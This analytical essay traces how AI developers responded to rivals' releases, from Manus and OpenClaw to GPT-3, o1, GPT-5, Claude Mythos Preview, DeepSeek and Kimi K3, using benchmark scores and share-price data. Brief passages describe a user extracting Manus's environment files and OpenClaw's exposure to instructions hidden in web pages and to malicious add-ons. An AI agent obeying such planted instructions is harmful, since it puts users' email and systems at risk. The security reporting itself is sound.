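Manus, made by a startup called Butterfly Effect, appeared on 6 March 2025, weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek had caused alarm with a cheap and capable model. Many people hoped Manus would have a similar impact. A user could ask it to compare apartments or sort a folder of job applications, then watch it open web pages, write small programs and assemble the result. Only people with an invitation code could use it, and some resold theirs online at high prices.

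Within days, a user got Manus to output files from its own working environment, which indicated that it ran on Anthropic's Claude and had access to 29 tools. Yichao Ji, the company's chief scientist, confirmed that Manus used Claude and adapted versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, so its release did not involve a more capable underlying model.

On GAIA, a benchmark of everyday research tasks for AI assistants, Manus scored 57.7% at the hardest level, compared with 47.6% for OpenAI's Deep Research. So its combination of models and tools was competitive with the best available product, even though Butterfly Effect had trained no frontier model. Early users found Manus much less reliable than the launch video suggested. When a TechCrunch reporter asked it to order a fried chicken sandwich, it crashed on the first attempt and failed to complete the order on the second. Overloaded servers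 may explain some of these failures.

Chinese developers responded quickly. Programmers connected with MetaGPT, an existing agent project, said they had built a free imitation called OpenManus in about three hours. Their copy probably didn't match the original, but the claim shows how little of Manus was secret. On 11 March Butterfly Effect announced a partnership with Alibaba's Qwen team to build a version for the Chinese market, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. In April ByteDance and Baidu also introduced general-purpose agents.

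These companies were also watching other agents. OpenAI had released Operator, which uses a web browser, in January 2025 and Deep Research in February. In 2024, the Chinese company Zhipu had shown an agent that could operate a phone. ByteDance and Baidu would surely have built agents without Manus, but its popularity in China suggested that consumers there already wanted one and that a company could offer one without first training the world's best model.

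Butterfly Effect moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. In late December, Meta announced that it was buying the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion, and in January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports and investment. Meta had its own models and thousands of AI staff. Its willingness to pay this much for a business that ran largely on a competitor's model suggests that it lacked such a product and paying customers for it.

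### OpenClaw

OpenClaw began as a personal project called Clawdbot, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published in November 2025. After Anthropic objected that the name was too close to Claude, Steinberger changed it twice in the last week of January 2026. The program runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It can read files, use a browser, run commands and start scheduled work on its own. The user chooses which company's model the program uses.

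Anyone could download OpenClaw's code, so people could judge it by using it instead of relying on a demonstration. By early February more than 100,000 people had bookmarked the project on GitHub, unusually many for software a few months old. Users liked that it remembered earlier conversations and acted without waiting for a prompt.

Independent testing of OpenClaw concentrated on security, and the results were bad. An assistant that can read someone's email and run commands is dangerous if a stranger can influence it, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page. OpenClaw also let people install add-ons from a public directory. Koi Security examined 2,857 of these and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. Several companies told employees to keep OpenClaw off their work computers.

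Large developers already had their own models and agents. Anthropic had introduced Cowork, which works with the files on a user's computer, on 12 January, before most people had heard of Steinberger's project. But these companies had good reason not to release anything like it, because a company with a reputation and many customers would have been blamed for accidents that users accepted from a free hobby program. Google had hesitated over chatbots for much the same reason.

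OpenAI responded by hiring Steinberger. Altman announced in mid-February that Steinberger would work on the next generation of personal agents, and that OpenClaw would continue as an open-source project under a foundation. In March Nvidia presented NemoClaw, which added security controls to OpenClaw for business users. In China, Tencent and Alibaba offered to host OpenClaw on their clouds, which helped them sell computing power.

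These responses were large given that OpenClaw was the work of one programmer, and some, such as security controls built specifically for it, were clearly caused by its release. They mostly concerned products. They could still speed up later training, because a more popular agent brings in revenue and shows developers where their models fail. But the companies that reacted were already training models to act as agents, and they mainly learned from OpenClaw how much access to their private lives people would give an agent.

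## Large capability gains: GPT-3, o1, GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenClaw prompted OpenAI, Nvidia and Tencent to act although it contained no new model. Conversely, rivals should sometimes carry on as before when a developer releases a much better model. GPT-3 is the oldest and best documented supposed example, and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview are later candidates. For all of them, the lack of a visible response in the first few weeks is weak evidence that rivals didn't react, because a company that decides to train a large model has nothing to show for months.

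### What GPT-3 could newly do

Before 2020, people usually adapted a language model to a new task by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) showed that a large enough model could often do without this. In *few-shot learning*, GPT-3 received an instruction and typically 10 to 100 examples in its prompt, and continued the pattern without any change to its parameters. It could unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic and use a new word in a sentence after seeing it defined once. It also wrote news articles that human judges struggled to tell from real ones.

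GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, it scored 85, compared with 55 for GPT-2. On the quiz benchmark TriviaQA, it got 64.3% right from an instruction alone and 71.2% with examples, which matched or beat every fine-tuned system that also had to answer from memory. It still did poorly on some tests, such as ANLI, which measures how well a model can tell whether one sentence follows from another.

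The most useful result for competitors was probably the comparison across model sizes. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. The bigger models also tended to gain more from the examples in the prompt. These results gave competitors no reason to think that the gains would end at 175 billion parameters.

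### Gwern's complaint

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern complained that the GPT-3 announcement "appears to have sunk almost without a trace". OpenAI had published the paper without a blog post or a press campaign. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalled much scoffing at the waste of training a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate benchmark gains.

*Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Ben Cottier's study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, cites an account that OpenAI tried to avoid hype in the GPT-3 paper and included the model's weaknesses. OpenAI also held the paper back for some months, partly out of concern about speeding up AI. "But it's months, it doesn't really count," a staff member said. Cottier guesses that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, seven months before the paper came out.

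The model drew wide attention that summer, after OpenAI gave some people access through its API and they posted the results on Twitter. As with ChatGPT later, people were more impressed by what they saw it do than by its published scores.

Gwern's more serious complaint was about other developers. Google Brain and DeepMind had the money, computers and staff to train such a model, but Gwern thought they didn't believe that making a simple model bigger would keep working. Google Brain was too interested in near-term products, and DeepMind expected to have to invent many separate algorithms first. On 26 October 2020, five months after the paper, Gwern noted that no other model had come near GPT-3 or even passed the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG. Gwern was counting only *dense* models, which use all their parameters on every piece of text. Google had a 600-billion-parameter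 *sparse* model, which uses only some of its parameters at a time and takes less computation to run than its size suggests.

Gwern was right about what the public could see, but two of the developers who seemed to be ignoring GPT-3 were training a comparable model or getting ready to. DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, in November and December 2020. The Korean internet company Naver had put new supercomputers into operation that October, which it later used for a model slightly larger than GPT-3.

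### Why the replies took a year

The first models comparable to GPT-3 appeared about a year after it. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) dates Huawei's model to April 2021, and *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) dates Microsoft and Nvidia's to October and Gopher to December of that year. News reports give exact dates for two others, Naver's Korean model (Daum, *Naver unveils first 'hyperscale' AI platform*, 2021) and an Israeli one (Globes, *Shashua's A121 Labs launches NLP model to rival GPT-3*, 2021).

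| Developer | Country | Model | Parameters | Announced | Calendar months after GPT-3's paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | China | PanGu-α | Over 100 billion | April 2021 | 11 |
| Naver | South Korea | HyperCLOVA | 204 billion | 25 May 2021 | 12 |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | Jurassic-1 Jumbo | 178 billion | 11 August 2021 | 15 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | United States | Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | October 2021 | 17 |
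| DeepMind | United Kingdom | Gopher | 280 billion | December 2021 | 19 |

DeepMind comes last in the table and, judged by announcements, would have seemed the slowest of the five, but it was probably the first to have a better model than GPT-3. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier's summary of the project, reports that DeepMind finished training Gopher seven months after GPT-3's publication, and estimates that it could have published nine months earlier than it did.

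The time it takes to build a model accounts for much of the rest. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3. According to *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, the project took 78 days, including 33 days of training, and Meta published about four months after training ended. That is around six and a half months from start to publication, with faster chips and better free software than anyone had in 2020. Cottier puts the computing cost of GPT-3 at $49 million, including experiments, and that of OPT-175B at $6 million. A company starting in summer 2020 also had to find people who could keep such a large training run going. Naver took seven months from switching on its supercomputers to unveiling HyperCLOVA.

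A lag of about a year therefore leaves perhaps a few months for noticing GPT-3, arguing about it and finding the money, so competitors were a little slow but not indifferent. According to an account on Futurium, a European Commission website, Naver had invested heavily in very large models since autumn 2020, a few months after the GPT-3 paper.

These companies' own comparisons also suggest that they had GPT-3 in mind. AI21 Labs advertised Jurassic-1 Jumbo as "slightly larger than OpenAI's GPT-3". It had 3 billion more parameters, which makes no noticeable difference to a model but was useful for publicity. Naver likewise pointed out that its model had 204 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

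*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes a "spike" of such announcements about a year after GPT-3 and attributes it to money and prestige. Performance improved predictably with model size, so a company could estimate what it would get for its investment, which is unusual in research. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) adds national prestige as a likely motive for HyperCLOVA and Yuan 1.0, a Chinese model with 245 billion parameters.

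### How much GPT-3 sped rivals up

Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* estimates the counterfactual effect directly. Its best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% interval from one month to 18. Few estimates of this kind exist for any release, and the wide interval appropriately reflects the uncertainty.

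Part of the evidence is how early GPT-3 arrived. Cottier made three estimates of when people in the field would have expected such a model: July 2020 (weighted 50%), from the upper range of past training runs; June 2022 (30%), from the average trend; and May 2021 (20%), from a researcher's remark that GPT-3 had moved other labs about a year ahead. The weighted average is April 2021, 11 months after the GPT-3 paper. If a rival would otherwise have produced a comparable model that month, Gopher, finished in December 2020, came four months early. This is a very rough check, since the expected date was for any developer, not DeepMind specifically, but four months is well within Cottier's range.

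The main reason to doubt that GPT-3 had a large effect on DeepMind is that the company had already started scaling up language models. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who joined from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues began this work soon after he arrived, though "GPT-3 did add an organizational push". Cottier couldn't tell whether the push came from inside knowledge of GPT-3, from the paper or from the excitement that followed.

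Rethink Priorities concludes that most developers mainly lacked computing power, and after that expertise, and a paper could provide neither. Google and DeepMind had both and lacked only the insight that very large language models were so useful and improved so predictably, which a paper could provide. Gwern's essay quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener making a similar point about the atomic bomb, that the most valuable secret was that it could be built.

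GPT-3 was thus an advance under both definitions, though competitors' response took time to become visible. A weaker form of Gwern's complaint still holds. The largest of these rival models had three times as many parameters as GPT-3, while GPT-3 had ten times as many as its largest predecessor, so competitors matched GPT-3's scale without making a comparable jump of their own. By early 2022 they had caught up in capability too. In Epoch AI's older table, Gopher scores 104.0 and Megatron-Turing NLG 110.0, against 104.6 for InstructGPT, the best model outsiders could then use. The intervals are more than 25 points wide, so the order of the three is unreliable, but the scores show no sign of an OpenAI lead.

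### o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Epoch AI scores them at 135.8 and 136.6 respectively, which puts the smaller and cheaper o1-mini nominally ahead. The 6.6-point gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the largest in Epoch's frontier series, which covers the 39 months from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. The full o1, which Epoch dates to 17 December, added another 6.0 points. These two gains, 96 days apart, make up 35% of the frontier's total gain over the series.

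The exact size of the first step was partly luck. On 24 September Google released an updated Gemini 1.5 Pro that scores 132.7. If OpenAI had launched the same models two weeks later, the step would have been 4.0 points, still larger than any step since the full o1.

The public took much less notice of o1 than of ChatGPT, and investors showed none of the alarm that DeepSeek's R1 caused four months later. At first only paying ChatGPT users and some developers had access, and OpenAI limited the paying users to 30 messages a week with o1-preview. The model was slow and could not browse the web or process images. It was far better than GPT-4o at mathematics, science and programming, but some people preferred the older model for everyday writing.

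Rival developers responded quickly. Each of these companies had a reasoning model of its own in public use within six months:

| Developer | First public reasoning model | Date | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

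The first three were previews, and DeepSeek did not release the finished R1 until 20 January 2025. These replies came much sooner than the replies to GPT-3 because a developer can make a reasoning model by giving an existing model more reinforcement learning, without months of pretraining.

Ten weeks is so short that some of this work had probably begun before o1 came out. Journalists had been writing about OpenAI's reasoning project, under the code names Q* and Strawberry, since November 2023, and researchers had known for years that models do better when they write out intermediate steps. In September, OpenAI showed that the approach worked in a product and published charts in which scores kept rising as the company used more reinforcement learning and let the model think for longer. This gave rivals a strong reason to put more people and processors on the problem. OpenAI hid the model's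 raw reasoning and did not publish the training method, so rivals had to work out the method themselves.

Rivals also caught up with the o1 models sooner than they had with GPT-4. No rival passed GPT-4 on the ECI until Claude 3 Opus narrowly did so after 352 days. DeepSeek's R1, with a score of 139.7, passed o1-mini after 130 days, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 144.6, passed the full o1 after 104 days.

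The general speed-up that followed o1's release can't simply be credited to the release. OpenAI itself set ten of the 13 records in Epoch AI's reasoning series, and the effect-based definition excludes a developer's own later progress. Anthropic stayed on its old trend until late 2025, as nostalgebraist pointed out. Reasoning methods clearly spread to rivals and improved their models, but how much of this the release caused depends on when rivals would have developed the methods on their own. Companies that could produce a preview in ten to 14 weeks might have got there only some months later without it. Even so, o1 is a poor example of a gain that rivals ignored, since the people who ignored it were mostly outside the industry.

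### GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after more than two years of anticipation, and many users were disappointed. Some missed GPT-4o's warmer manner so much that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Yet the model took the top score on the ECI. Whether it was a big advance depends almost entirely on the model one compares it with:

| Compared with | ECI | GPT-5's lead |
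|---|---|---|
| o3-pro, the best earlier public model | 147.5 | 2.5 |
| Grok 4, the best model from a rival | 146.9 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 129.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 23.8 |

The first row shows the capability gain, which is uncertain because o3-pro's interval extends to 151.3, above GPT-5's score of 150. The GPT-4o row is closer to what a non-paying user might have noticed, because GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's standard model. But GPT-5 scored 150 when reasoning at length, and ChatGPT often answered simple questions with a faster, weaker version.

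The last row matches what people expected from the name. Epoch AI separately compared the GPT generations using METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's (5.2 doublings), and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's (4.6 doublings). Progress hadn't slowed by this measure, because GPT-5 came out sooner after GPT-4 than GPT-4 had after GPT-3. The horizon doubled about every six and a half months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about every six months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

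Epoch calls its approach naive. It compared benchmarks that people cared about in each period, since most of the older ones had become too easy. For three benchmarks, it had to use later versions of GPT-4, which probably understates GPT-5's gain.

GPT-5 felt like a smaller advance than GPT-4 because the public had already received most of the improvement. Nine models broke the record between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and together they supplied 21.3 of the 23.8 points gained. GPT-5 added the other 2.5. Fewer models led up to GPT-4, which is 7.2 points above GPT-3.5 in Epoch's older table, almost three times GPT-5's gain.

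Rivals had watched the same nine releases, so they learned little from GPT-5. Within days of the launch, apparently in response, xAI made its best model, Grok 4, free to use, which widened access but did not improve capability. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1 two days before GPT-5. Companies can respond in advance to a launch they know is coming, but Opus 4.1 was only 1.4 points better than Opus 4, and there is no sign that Anthropic rushed it. No reports have emerged of an alarm at Google or Anthropic like OpenAI's in December.

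The models that followed don't suggest one either. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September, scores 146.9, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November, scores 146.1. Gemini 3 Pro was the first rival to pass GPT-5, 103 days after GPT-5's launch, and Google must have been preparing a model of that size well before August.

GPT-5 was therefore a small step that drew a small response. It looks like a huge advance that competitors didn't respond to only if its capability gain is measured from GPT-4, 29 months earlier, and the response over a few weeks. If both are measured from March 2023 to August 2025, the response was also large, because it includes everything competitors did in reaction to OpenAI's models, such as rushing to build reasoning models after o1.

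### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page *system card*, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not intend to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic's internal documents described the model as the most capable the company had developed. Anthropic judged a broad release irresponsible because the model was so good at cybersecurity. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as the people who maintain it. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare before less careful developers had equivalent models.

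The public frontier didn't move that day, so the capability step was zero. Epoch AI's September table has no score for Mythos Preview, so its lead over other models is hard to compare. The score of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released publicly nine weeks later, gives some idea of how large that lead might have been. If Mythos Preview had scored the same 162.5, it would have been 3.9 points above GPT-5.4 Pro, the best public model in early April. Fable 5's own step was only 0.8 points, because OpenAI had raised the record in the meantime.

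On 16 April Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone. It scores 155.9, below GPT-5.4 Pro. For a few weeks Anthropic was doing roughly what Gwern remembered Amodei describing in 2022, keeping its best model back and selling a lesser one. But Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what attackers might do with it, while the policy Gwern remembered was meant to avoid pushing competitors forward.

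The announcement did little to serve that older purpose. Competitors could not use the model, but they could read its 244-page system card, the kind of demonstration that Anthropic had said in 2023 it aimed to be thoughtful about. Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* had argued that a single developer who wants to slow the spread of a capability does best to hide even the model's existence. Anthropic could hardly have done so while asking other companies to use the model on their software, and secrecy would also have kept a serious risk from the public. But the plan depended on defenders having a head start, which would shrink if the announcement led any rival to work faster.

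The launches in the weeks after Claude Mythos Preview don't show whether any rival responded to it. Meta released Muse Spark the next day, too soon to be a response. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and its Pro version scored 161.7, raising the record by 3.2 points, the biggest step since the full o1. Sixteen days is enough time to bring a launch forward but not to train a model. The date also fits the gaps between OpenAI's other record-setting releases that year, so it can be explained without a response to Mythos Preview. Google's next model on the list, Gemini 3.5 Flash, came six weeks after the system card and scores slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had released in February.

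Some responses would also not show up in general model launches. A rival that took the announcement seriously might have tested its own models for the same skills, offered them to security teams or restricted them, none of which would change an ECI score. Mythos Preview shows that a developer can tell rivals about a large gain without releasing the model. Launch dates alone don't show whether its rivals raced to respond or were indifferent.

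### Which gains went unanswered

OpenAI's quiet release of GPT-3.5 in its API is the best example of a large gain in public capability that drew no visible response from competitors. They responded differently to GPT-3 because in 2020 Google and DeepMind had nothing like it and had some doubt about whether it was worth building. By March 2022 they had strong unreleased models of their own.

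## What rivals learn from a release: DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and research on competitive response

Google reacted to ChatGPT within weeks but did nothing visible about GPT-3.5, a model of about the same ability. The two releases differed mainly in what Google could learn from them. Developers can learn from a rival's release that something is feasible, that people want it, that it is cheaper than they thought, or that their own models have fallen in the rankings. Rivals learned mostly about feasibility from o1 and mostly about demand from ChatGPT. Only the change in rank can be read directly from capability scores. Whether the rest is news to a rival depends on what it believed beforehand, which benchmarks don't measure.

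A simple decision rule shows why beliefs matter so much. Suppose a rival is deciding whether to spend *C* on a project that will work with probability *p*. If it works, it brings in new profits *V* and saves *L*, the existing business that the rival would otherwise lose to competitors. The rival should go ahead if

*p* × (*V* + *L*) > *C*

News of feasibility raises *p*, news of demand raises *V*, news of low cost reduces *C*, and a fall in rank raises *L*. If *V* + *L* is $1 billion and *C* is $500 million, a company that gives the project a 30% chance of success stays out, because it expects only $300 million. If a competitor's release raises that estimate to 80%, the company goes ahead. A company that already put the chance at 70% would go ahead with or without the release.

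News of low cost reduces *C* for everyone, but new competitors may then enter and push down prices, which lowers *V*. A company could therefore reasonably respond by investing more or by giving up.

### DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released two important models within a month. Only the second caused alarm, although the news about cost came out with the first.

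DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. Epoch AI scores it at 133.1, about four points above both Llama 3.1-405B and OpenAI's latest GPT-4o. DeepSeek's technical report, dated the next day, gave the training cost as $5.576 million. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares this with Stanford's estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Llama 3.1-405B. If the figures are comparable, DeepSeek had trained a higher-scoring model than Meta's for about a thirtieth of the money. Yet the report drew little attention outside the industry.

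R1, a reasoning model with open weights, followed on 20 January. Unusually for the time, it showed users its reasoning. It scored three points below o1, then the best public model, on the ECI. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. On Monday 27 January, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia closed 17% below Friday's close.

By then the training cost had been public for a month. Investors may have ignored it at first because V3 was well behind the best models, and reacted only when R1 suggested that a company could nearly match them at a similar cost. Or most investors may not have read the technical report. Taboga notes that prices moved only after the first adoption figures and outside analyses of R1 had circulated, which fits either explanation.

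The $5.576 million was also easy to misread. It leaves out the cost of turning the base model into R1, as well as earlier research and *ablation* experiments, in which developers remove parts of a design to see what each contributes. A peer-reviewed account put the computing cost of R1's reinforcement learning at about $294,000, but it came out in September 2025, long after the fall in share prices. Taboga adds that most of the evidence for DeepSeek's efficiency came from DeepSeek itself, and that later analyses raised doubts about it.

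DeepSeek made R1's weights public, so rival developers could rent chips, run the model and work out what an answer cost. Checking the training cost would have meant repeating the training. A cautious rival therefore had good evidence that a near-frontier reasoning model could be cheap to run, but weaker evidence that R1 had been cheap to train.

Neither DeepSeek model raised the public frontier, and two later Chinese releases, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, didn't either:

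| Model | Released | ECI (90% interval) | Best public model then | Points behind | Days since a public model first beat that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 26 December 2024 | 133.1 (128.6–135.6) | o1, 142.7 | 9.6 | 105 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) | o1, 142.7 | 3.0 | 34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24 April 2026 | 149.2 (147.5–151.2) | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 12.5 | 260 |
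| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 5.2 | 133 |

The two releases that Taboga links to falls in share prices, R1 and Kimi K3, came closest to the frontier. Capability therefore helps explain which releases people noticed, but not why a model three points short of the record would cut a chipmaker's value by 17%.

### How developers answered R1

Epoch AI's table lists no models between V3 and R1, then lists new ones from Google, Alibaba and OpenAI in the 16 days after R1. Few companies launch anything over Christmas and New Year, so this cluster may not be a rush to respond to R1. The most relevant of these models, OpenAI's o3-mini, came out 11 days after R1 and scores 141.5, slightly more than R1. OpenAI could have moved the launch by a few days because of R1, but it can't have built the model in that time.

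Frontier developers also had less to learn from R1 than investors did. They already knew from DeepSeek's November preview that the company could make reasoning models, and from o1 that the method worked. R1 was new to them mainly because it combined a low price with open weights.

The best evidence that American companies responded to R1's open weights is OpenAI's release of its own open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025. The larger one scores 140.7, a point above the original R1, but Alibaba had released an open-weight model scoring 144.8 eleven days earlier. If gpt-oss was a response to R1, it changed how OpenAI distributed models but did not advance the frontier. Taboga also mentions Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron as American responses to Chinese open-weight models. But Epoch AI's table includes versions of both from February 2024, eleven months before R1, so R1 can at most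 have encouraged Google and Nvidia to continue.

Developers went on to buy more chips, although investors had apparently reasoned that they would buy fewer if good models needed less computing power. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, weekly use grew from about 0.5 trillion tokens when R1 came out to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share handled by the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% to 23%, but the number of tokens they processed still grew nearly fortyfold.

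Taboga explains this by the *Jevons paradox*, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can lead people to consume more of it in total. Nobody can say how much of the growth came from R1, because reasoning models and agents also need more tokens for each task. Still, a developer that bought fewer chips because of R1 would probably have regretted it.

By the time DeepSeek released V4, cheap and capable Chinese models were no longer a surprise. V4-Pro came out a day after GPT-5.5 and scored far below it. It also scored slightly below two models that Moonshot and Zhipu, another Chinese company, had released earlier that month. Leading developers could not have learned from V4-Pro that they had fallen in rank. The next record came 46 days later, with Claude Fable 5, and the dates of the launches in between can be explained without V4.

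### Kimi K3 and the share-price evidence

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026, and share prices fell again. In Epoch AI's table, K3 scores 3.8 points higher than Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, the best earlier Chinese model.

Unlike R1, K3 was not a bargain. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half OpenAI's price for GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used a lot of tokens. Running all the tests in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another measure of general capability, cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $640 with xAI's somewhat weaker Grok 4.5. K3 was also the slowest of the six models Taboga compares.

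Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, set the falls in share prices after R1 and K3 side by side:

| | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chipmakers | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
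| Zhipu | No data | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. Taboga interprets R1 as news about how much computing power AI needs, which hurt the companies that supply it. K3 was more plausibly news that one more company could offer nearly the best models at the usual price, which hurt developers who had little else to sell. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 was released, and MiniMax had a similar niche. Alibaba also develops models, but it has other businesses.

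This reading is sensible, but the evidence for it is rough. Taboga measures the change in closing price from the first day of each period to the last, but doesn't subtract the change expected without the release, as a fuller study would. Taboga chose the dates from market commentary and calls their exact boundaries somewhat arbitrary. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July investors were also revaluing chip companies and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. These events could have deepened the falls or partly hidden them, so Taboga warns that the figures are not even upper limits on the models' effect.

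K3 is an especially doubtful explanation for the July fall in chip shares, because Nvidia fell less than the index of chipmakers. The fall in Zhipu's shares is harder to attribute to general news, though something else specific to the company could have contributed. Zhipu and MiniMax weren't publicly traded in January 2025, so the table can't show whether investors would have thought R1 was bad for them too.

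Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash five days after K3, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 eight days after K3. Opus 5 scores 161.6, above K3, while Gemini 3.6 Flash scores 154.1, below it. Some commentators speculated that American developers keep finished models in reserve to respond to rivals' releases. Taboga finds the sequence consistent with this but knows of no public evidence for it.

The release dates give little support to the idea. Anthropic had released models on 28 May, 9 June and 30 June, so another on 24 July roughly fit its recent pace. Four developers released models that appear in Epoch AI's table in the eight days before K3, compared with two in the eight days after. Google and Anthropic must have had their models almost ready when K3 came out, but that would also be true if they had already planned to launch them that soon.

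Within days of releasing K3, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it could not serve everyone who wanted to use the model. This reduced the pressure on its rivals.

### Learning from a model's answers

Rivals can also learn from a release through *distillation*, which means asking the model many questions and training their own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot, which it said was targeting Claude's ability to reason through tasks, use tools and program. The best results later reported for K3 were in those areas. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it trained K3 on such data, and the allegations remain in dispute.

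Taboga gives two reasons why copying a model this way may be harder than it sounds. One is that errors build up over long tasks. If the copy departs from the original's behaviour with probability *ε* at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one departure in *T* steps is

1 − (1 − *ε*)^*T*

If a copy has a 1% chance of departing from the original's behavior at each step, it has a 63% chance of departing at least once in a 100-step task. It may then face a situation the original never encountered, with no example of what to do next. Reinforcement learning gives a model practice at recovering from its own mistakes. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because a single departure need not ruin a task and a developer can add its own reinforcement learning after distilling.

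The other reason is that developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, and the reasoning would be the most useful part to copy. Taboga concludes that nobody yet knows how well distillation works against these defences.

A rival that had predicted a new model's score exactly could still distill the model by training on its answers. If distillation works well, a strong public model can speed up weaker developers even when its release doesn't surprise them.

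### Research on competitors in other industries

For decades, management researchers have studied how companies react to competitors, mostly in industries where they can observe far more moves than AI developers have made. Chen, Smith and Grimm examined moves by US airlines in *Action Characteristics as Predictors of Competitive Responses* (1992). A move drew more responses when it affected more competitors and when it threatened markets that mattered more to them. Strategic moves, and moves that took a lot of effort to carry out, drew fewer and slower responses. A new hub would be a strategic move, and a fare cut a tactical one. Airlines with a lot at stake in the threatened market reacted slowly, although Chen and colleagues had expected them to react quickly.

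The finding about effort fits AI well. Programmers said they had imitated Manus in about three hours, while the first models comparable to GPT-3 took about a year. The finding about high stakes fits less well, because Google had more to lose from chatbots than almost anyone and was slow to release one, but reacted quickly once ChatGPT became popular.

Chen and Miller (1994), in *Competitive attack, retaliation and performance*, asked how a company can attack a market without provoking its rivals. They found that the visibility of the attack, the ease of answering it in kind, and how central the market was to rivals could each raise the chance of retaliation without the others. Attacks that were both visible and easy to answer were especially likely to provoke a response. The data didn't support the prediction, drawn from theories of motivation, that rivals would retaliate only when all three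 conditions were present. Under that prediction, a company could avoid retaliation by, for example, keeping its attack quiet.

This suggests that keeping quiet may not be enough to prevent a response from competitors. GPT-3.5's low profile may have helped it avoid one, but when Anthropic kept the first Claude private, OpenAI, which had a chatbot nearly ready, apparently still reacted to a rumour of it.

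In *New Product Announcement Signals and Incumbent Reactions* (1995), Robertson, Eliashberg and Rymon tested hypotheses on managers in the United States and Britain about how companies react when a rival announces a product that is not yet on sale. Such announcements are the closest equivalent to a demonstration like Sora's. According to a summary by Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan in *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?* (2004), the reaction depended on factors such as the company's commitment to that type of product and the patent protection available, and companies sometimes responded through other parts of their marketing instead of with a new product. xAI apparently did something similar when it made Grok 4 free after GPT-5's launch.

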